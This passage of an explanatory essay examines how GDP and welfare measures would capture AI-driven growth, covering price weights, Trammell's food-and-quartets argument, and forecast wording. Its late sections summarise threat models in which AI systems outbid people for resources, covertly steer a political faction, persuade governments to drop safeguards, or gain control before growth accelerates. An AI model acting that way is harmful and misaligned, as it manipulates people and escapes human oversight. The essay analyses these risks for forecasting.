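The second step is the hardest. The detailed US tables have no category that contains only AI, although they distinguish three kinds of blade for powered circular saws. US agencies also don't collect prices specifically for AI products, so an official deflator would probably need private data, as Korinek and McKelvey's does. Because new government surveys would take many years, Highfill and colleagues suggest using company reports and commercial databases instead.

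Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) went further in September 2026, announcing in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* that it would develop an account for AI that follows the core principles of the national accounts. Brookings, a US think tank, wants such accounts to identify AI assets and services separately. It also wants statisticians to measure costs that the present accounts miss, such as cyber risk and the loss of privacy.

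Korinek and McKelvey suggest that their figures for spending, physical compute and quality-adjusted output could go into a satellite account without changing headline GDP. Treating the AI sector as an island is more radical because it counts the AI service as a final product. A satellite account would show how much of the law firm's 100 came from AI, but the service would still be an input to the firm's advice.

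## How do price weights and the purpose of the measure change the answer?

In calculating real growth, the weights that statisticians give to different goods can matter as much as how fast each good grows. If gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is its share of spending, real growth is

g = σ₁ × g₁ + σ₂ × g₂ + … + σₙ × gₙ

where the shares add up to one. Suppose that output of machine goods, meaning those that only AI systems and robots use, doubles in a year, while output of human goods grows by 2%.

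| Machine goods' share of spending | Contribution of machine goods | Contribution of human goods | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 1.9 points | 6.9% |
| 50% | 50 points | 1 point | 51% |
| 95% | 95 points | 0.1 points | 95.1% |

The number of machines grows at the same rate in every row. Growth reaches Davidson's 30% threshold once machine goods make up about 29% of spending. If their share were 5%, output of machine goods would have to rise more than sixfold in a year to reach the threshold.

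Only final output enters the weights, so measured growth can depend on whether what AI systems buy counts as final output. Suppose people consume goods worth 95 and companies buy new machines worth 5. AI systems also buy compute worth 95, which they use up without making anything else. Output of machines and compute then doubles, and output of the goods people consume grows by 2%. Growth is 6.9% if statisticians treat the compute as an input. If they treated it as consumption, machines and compute would make up just over half of spending, and growth would be 52%.

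Spending shares depend on prices as well as quantities. If the quantity of machine goods doubles every year at constant prices, their share of spending rises from 5% to more than half within five years, and growth then exceeds 50%. If their price halves every year while the quantity still doubles, buyers spend no more on them than before, so their share stays just below 5% and growth stays below 7%.

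When prices change a lot within a year, statisticians also have to choose between old and new prices as weights. Suppose machine goods start with half of spending, double in quantity and fall in price by three quarters, while other goods grow 2% in quantity and their prices stay the same. Growth is then 51% at the old prices and 22% at the new ones. The official US index takes the geometric average of the two, 35.5%.

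### Food and string quartets

Philip Trammell, who works at the research group Epoch AI, thinks the price weights are a problem even when people use all the output and statisticians measure it perfectly. In his August 2026 essay, he accepts that people usually live better in countries with higher GDP, and that within one country they are usually better off in years and centuries when GDP is higher. But these comparisons don't show which of two possible futures would be better. He argues that, given two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

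Real GDP would be a reliable guide to welfare if people had common, homothetic preferences. Preferences are common if everyone wants the same things, and homothetic if people at any given prices divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Someone who spends a tenth of a small income on food, for example, would also spend a tenth of a large one on it. Under these conditions, higher real consumption always means that people are better off, whichever goods became plentiful first. Real people's preferences don't meet these conditions. As Trammell remarks, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

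In Trammell's example, people at first consume only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and once performances are common, their number grows by 1% a year. There is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from either good. As food becomes plentiful, an extra meal is worth less and less. The price of food relative to quartets falls faster than its relative quantity rises, so a growing share of spending goes to quartets.

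| Food's share of spending | Quartets' share | Real growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 75% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 25% | 75% | 2% |
| close to 0% | close to 100% | close to 1% |

People are better off throughout than they would have been without the invention, because they have just as much food, plus music. Yet if quartets took half of all spending for 50 years, real GDP would grow 4.4-fold, compared with 11.5-fold without them.

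If the musicians then stopped playing, real GDP would fall further. People would have the same food as if nobody had invented quartets, but real GDP would be much lower. Two economies can therefore start and finish with the same goods but have different measured growth.

The two economies end up producing identical goods, so even a measure of production shouldn't distinguish between them. This answers the objection that GDP measures production and was never meant to measure welfare. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) answers it less directly, by arguing that a world with infinitely more GDP would still not be a better one.

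GDP can also grow enormously without a similar rise in prosperity. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described an economy in which the only good is horses. If the number of horses doubles, so does GDP, and this can go on forever. But people with only horses would never live as well as a middle-class American does today, however many they had.

### A model in which every good explodes

Trammell also built a model in which output of every good eventually becomes infinite while GDP growth never changes. The model has an endless series of goods, and each one gets cheaper at an accelerating rate until it becomes free in unlimited quantities on a certain date. Again, people can get only limited satisfaction from any one good, so they spend their money on goods that aren't free yet, and only on those that will become free within the next unit of time.

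Let i be the time left until a good becomes free, as a fraction of a chosen unit of time. People buy a quantity −log(i) of the good, which grows at a rate of −1 ÷ (i × log(i)). The good's weight in spending is −4 × i × log(i). Multiplying the growth rate by the weight gives 4 for every good, so real GDP always grows at a rate of 4 per unit of time. If the unit is a century, that is 4% a year.

| Years until the good is free | Units bought | Growth in quantity per year | Weight relative to the average good |
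|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.11 | 10.5% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 2.9% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 4.3% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 21.7% | 0.18 |

In its last year, a good's output grows faster and faster without limit, but by then people spend almost nothing on it. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can now open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books instead. He suspects that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been steady for so long.

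### Replies to Trammell

Trammell's earlier piece, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), applies the argument to an economy in which machines do all the work. Output of an old good doubles every year, but people spend only 1/67 of their money on it and the rest on a new good whose output has stopped growing. GDP therefore grows by 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5%, a year. Without the new good, it would have doubled every year.

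Jess Riedel replied in the comments that this was basically Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-growing services to take up a growing share of people's spending. He thought the result came from the assumption that people soon have enough of the old good, and had little to do with automation. He expected human-level AI to make GDP grow fast as long as enough people had wants with no upper limit. Some might want planet-sized computers, for example, or a voyage to the Andromeda galaxy.

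Trammell accepted the name Baumol's disease for this, but noted that economists usually blame the disease on things that only people can make, whereas in his example machines make everything. He expected new goods to arrive at about the same time as full automation, because the same advances would make both possible. But he would be surprised if the effect outweighed the direct boost from automation. The effect could even add to growth if output of the new goods rose faster than average.

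So the dispute is largely about what people will want once they are far richer, which nobody knows. The argument is also limited because its examples concern consumption. In the economy of 100 machines, most spending would go to new machines, so statisticians would give them most of the weight, and GDP would explode however slowly the number of quartets grew.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction from Trammell's examples. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, studied the long-run shift of spending towards slow-growing industries. They found that if rising incomes or changing tastes caused the shift, Baumol's disease is twice as important for welfare as in the usual calculation. In that case, ordinary growth figures would overstate how much better off people have become.

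### Trammell's forecasts

Trammell's forecasts for growth after full automation vary enormously. He starts from how fast machines could copy themselves. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he thinks machines could eventually multiply faster. If GDP grew as fast, its growth rate would be a million to ten million times today's, unless natural resources ran short first.

He treats this as a natural central case but doesn't much trust it. After 25 years of growth at 30% a year, GDP would be about 700 times higher, and he has "no idea" how people that rich would choose between more variety and more of the same. For an economy that automates everything, he gives a 50% chance that growth would peak between ten times and a trillion times today's rate, and a 25% chance that the peak would be lower.

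He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will hold GDP growth to no more than ten times today's rate. It might be natural resources, historical artefacts, beaches or the human touch. Putting the two together gives

1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

as the chance that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so his median forecast for the peak is about 30%, which happens to be Davidson's threshold.

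If governments banned paid work and the renting of beaches and artefacts, some of these limits would disappear and GDP growth would explode, but people would be worse off. In the earlier example, a ban on string quartets would likewise speed up GDP growth and leave people worse off.

### When people and machines want different things

If statisticians counted AI systems as consumers, consumers would hardly all have the same preferences, since people and AI systems presumably want different things. In a simple example, people buy only food and AI systems only compute. People do 80% of the spending in the first year but only 20% in the second, because money has passed to the AI systems. Output of each good doubles once during the two years.

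| | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food doubles first, then compute | 80% | 80% | 224% |
| Compute doubles first, then food | 20% | 20% | 44% |

Both economies end up with twice as much food and twice as much compute, but real GDP more than triples in one and rises by less than half in the other. Each good's weight depends on how much money its buyers had in the year it doubled, which is unrelated to how much the economy can produce at the end.

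Neither the food nor the compute has this ambiguity when taken separately. Statisticians could avoid much of the problem by publishing one index for people and another for AI systems, as long as tastes within each group were similar enough.

Korinek asked "growth in what?" in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Davidson's report on explosive growth. He imagined humans and AI systems living on two islands. The humans sell oil to the AI systems and buy wonderful services from them, but those services make up only a small part of human consumption. Human GDP rises modestly while the AI systems' GDP almost doubles every year.

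Korinek called an AI take-off with relative stagnation in human GDP one of his central scenarios. He warned that human GDP could even fall if AI systems drove up the price of energy. He thought Davidson's focus on growth of 30% or more left out this possibility.

### Which measure for which purpose?

No single index suits every use that people now make of GDP.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
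|---|---|---|
| Judging living standards | Human consumption per person | Misses leisure, health and much of the value of new goods |
| Planning taxes | GDP, with AI GDP alongside | Doesn't show whether a government can collect the money |
| Tracking control over resources | Gross output or energy use | Doesn't show who benefits |

For living standards, human consumption has the advantage that machines can't raise it by building more machines. It still has the defects that Trammell describes, because food and string quartets are both human goods. Trammell and Jones therefore propose using the value of a statistical life, which Hornbeck and Logan used to estimate what slavery cost enslaved people. This value is what the rest of a person's life is worth to them, divided by what an extra dollar of spending is worth to them. Under certain conditions it follows that

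growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, one estimate of welfare growth is 2.3% a year (6.0% + 1% − 4.7%). At that rate, welfare was about seven times higher in 2024 than in 1940. Conventional calculations based on consumption show it only doubling.

The result is sensitive to the interest rate used. Trammell and Jones note that if the correct rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940. Interest rates might be very high during explosive growth, so the method could be least reliable when people most wanted to use it. According to Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, Trammell and Jones also acknowledge that people may value survival more because fewer now believe in heaven.

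A finance ministry instead needs to know what income it can tax. In a country with a GDP of 100, of which 60 is wages, a 30% tax on wages raises 18. If AI lifts GDP to 130 but cuts wages to 45, the tax raises only 13.5. GDP shows that there is more income to tax than before, and a tax of about 5% on the 85 that isn't wages would make up the loss. A measure of human consumption wouldn't show where that income was.

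AI GDP could add an earlier warning. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that tax authorities could use such measures to "stress test projections about the labor tax base" (*Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, 2026, as reproduced on the Global Advisors website). They argue that even an imperfect measure is better than assuming that the AI sector is small and slow-growing.

Trammell sees a related use for economic data. Legislators who disagree about how soon AI will change the economy could still agree on a law that takes effect only when an index passes a certain level. His example is a basic income that starts to grow once capital owners receive 80% of all income. In the country with the wage tax, their share has risen from 40% to 65%.

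A measure of AI systems' control over resources should count all the resources they use, including computing that adds nothing to GDP, such as calculating digits of pi that are then deleted. Gross output, which is measured before subtracting inputs, includes such computing, but software agents could inflate gross output by invoicing one another.

Energy use is harder to inflate. Trammell recommends it for tracking how fast civilisation is using up the resources of the universe, and Riedel also suggests measuring energy directly. Energy figures understate growth in computing because chips do more computing per unit of energy every year, but they still show how much energy is left for everyone else.

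If we measure technological change by fixing prices at some past date, one product can dominate the total without telling us much about how life has changed. Riedel points out that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that factories now make almost a sextillion a year. At 1949 prices, one year's transistors would be worth nearly a trillion trillion dollars, far more than everything else in the economy.

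### Machine growth that gives people nothing

People may have good reason to track machine activity even if they get nothing from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. If AI takes over the work, people lose the income that gave companies a reason to serve them.

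In the milder version of their scenario, GDP grows quickly and people may still get richer, through shares or a basic income, but they decide less and less of what the economy does. Eventually almost all activity might go into building computing infrastructure and running "human-incomprehensible calculations directed toward human-irrelevant goals". Kulveit and colleagues would regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fell, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources to their own ends.

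In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose people's incomes rise by 10% while the prices of what they buy rise by 30%. They can then afford 15% less. If goods for people start at half of all spending and the output of goods for AI systems doubles, real growth is still 42%.

Taxing AI profits wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by those taxes has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often true of states with large oil revenues. In the wage-tax example, the government could therefore have plenty of revenue while its voters have no power. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also want to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much those systems spend without supervision.

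Their scenario depends on AI continuing to improve while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming this kind of uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is reasonable, since mass unemployment or political conflict could disrupt the investment that progress relies on. But people could lose a lot of influence before that happened.

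GDP might also accelerate too late to be a useful warning, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in December 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He wrote that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays.

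To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies have to design products and build factories. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run couldn't replace many workers, but it might still be able to control a political faction from behind the scenes. An AI whose aims conflicted with people's might not need even that much power if it could persuade governments to ignore calls for more safeguards.

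Kokotajlo uses European expansion as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so growth should speed up somewhat before a catastrophe happens. He replies that faster growth might require automating, say, 30% of what people do, and that by then AI might already have the few abilities it needed to take control. Neither he nor his critics can show which abilities will come first, and he claims only that GDP is loosely connected to the danger. He thinks the market value of leading AI companies would be a better indicator.

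### The case for keeping the human meaning

Kulveit and colleagues say that growing GDP could hide people's loss of power, and Kokotajlo wants forecasters to rely on GDP less. Someone who shares these worries doesn't have to call machine activity economic growth, and can still want "growth" to mean that people get more.

Korinek supports that meaning, describing GDP as human-centred by definition because final goods are either things that people consume or equipment for producing such things. Riedel similarly treats GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world gets what it wants, and would measure anything else of interest directly. Energy use and computing capacity already have their own names. A voter who hears that the economy grew by 42% will assume that people have more, but in the example they have 15% less.

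However, Korinek's description fits the purpose of the accounts better than their practice, because GDP also includes machines that never make anything for a person. Someone who wants growth to reflect what people gain therefore has to measure human consumption, or use a version of GDP that leaves some machines out.

Looking only at human consumption would also be risky. Consumption could grow by a steady 2% a year while AI systems took over most of a country's land and electricity, and people might not notice until their food and heating became expensive.

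### How to word a forecast

A forecaster who is asked whether AI will cause explosive growth may be thinking of richer people or of busier machines. Two questions can keep these outcomes apart:

1. Will US real GDP in any year before 2050 exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year?
2. Will real human consumption per person in the United States do so?

Someone who gives a 20% probability to explosive growth in GDP and 5% to explosive growth in human consumption must think there is at least a 15% chance of the first without the second. From the GDP question alone, nobody could tell whether they expected everyone to get much richer. A forecaster interested in control over resources could add a third question, such as whether AI data centres will use more than half of the country's electricity.

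The question's wording should make clear how to treat AI systems. "Human consumption" should include services that governments provide for people and exclude anything AI systems buy for themselves, and "per person" should count only human beings. For GDP, the question should specify whether later changes to the accounting rules apply. Otherwise, a decision to count AI systems as consumers could raise measured growth from 6.9% to 52% even if the economy produced exactly the same things.

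It should also name the price index and the data release that will be used to settle the question. In the example where the price of machine goods fell by three quarters, growth was above 30% at the old prices and below 30% at the new ones. Different releases can also give different growth figures, as they apparently did for the US in early 2026.

Which countries a forecasting question covers affects how early it can give a warning. In the comments under a copy of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, because growth will probably speed up in a few countries first. A question about world GDP might resolve years later than one about those countries.

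The wording should also cover the possibility that no people are left. Human consumption would then be zero, and the second question should resolve as "no" from that point on. The first could still resolve as "yes" if machines kept compiling the statistics, unless its wording ruled that out.
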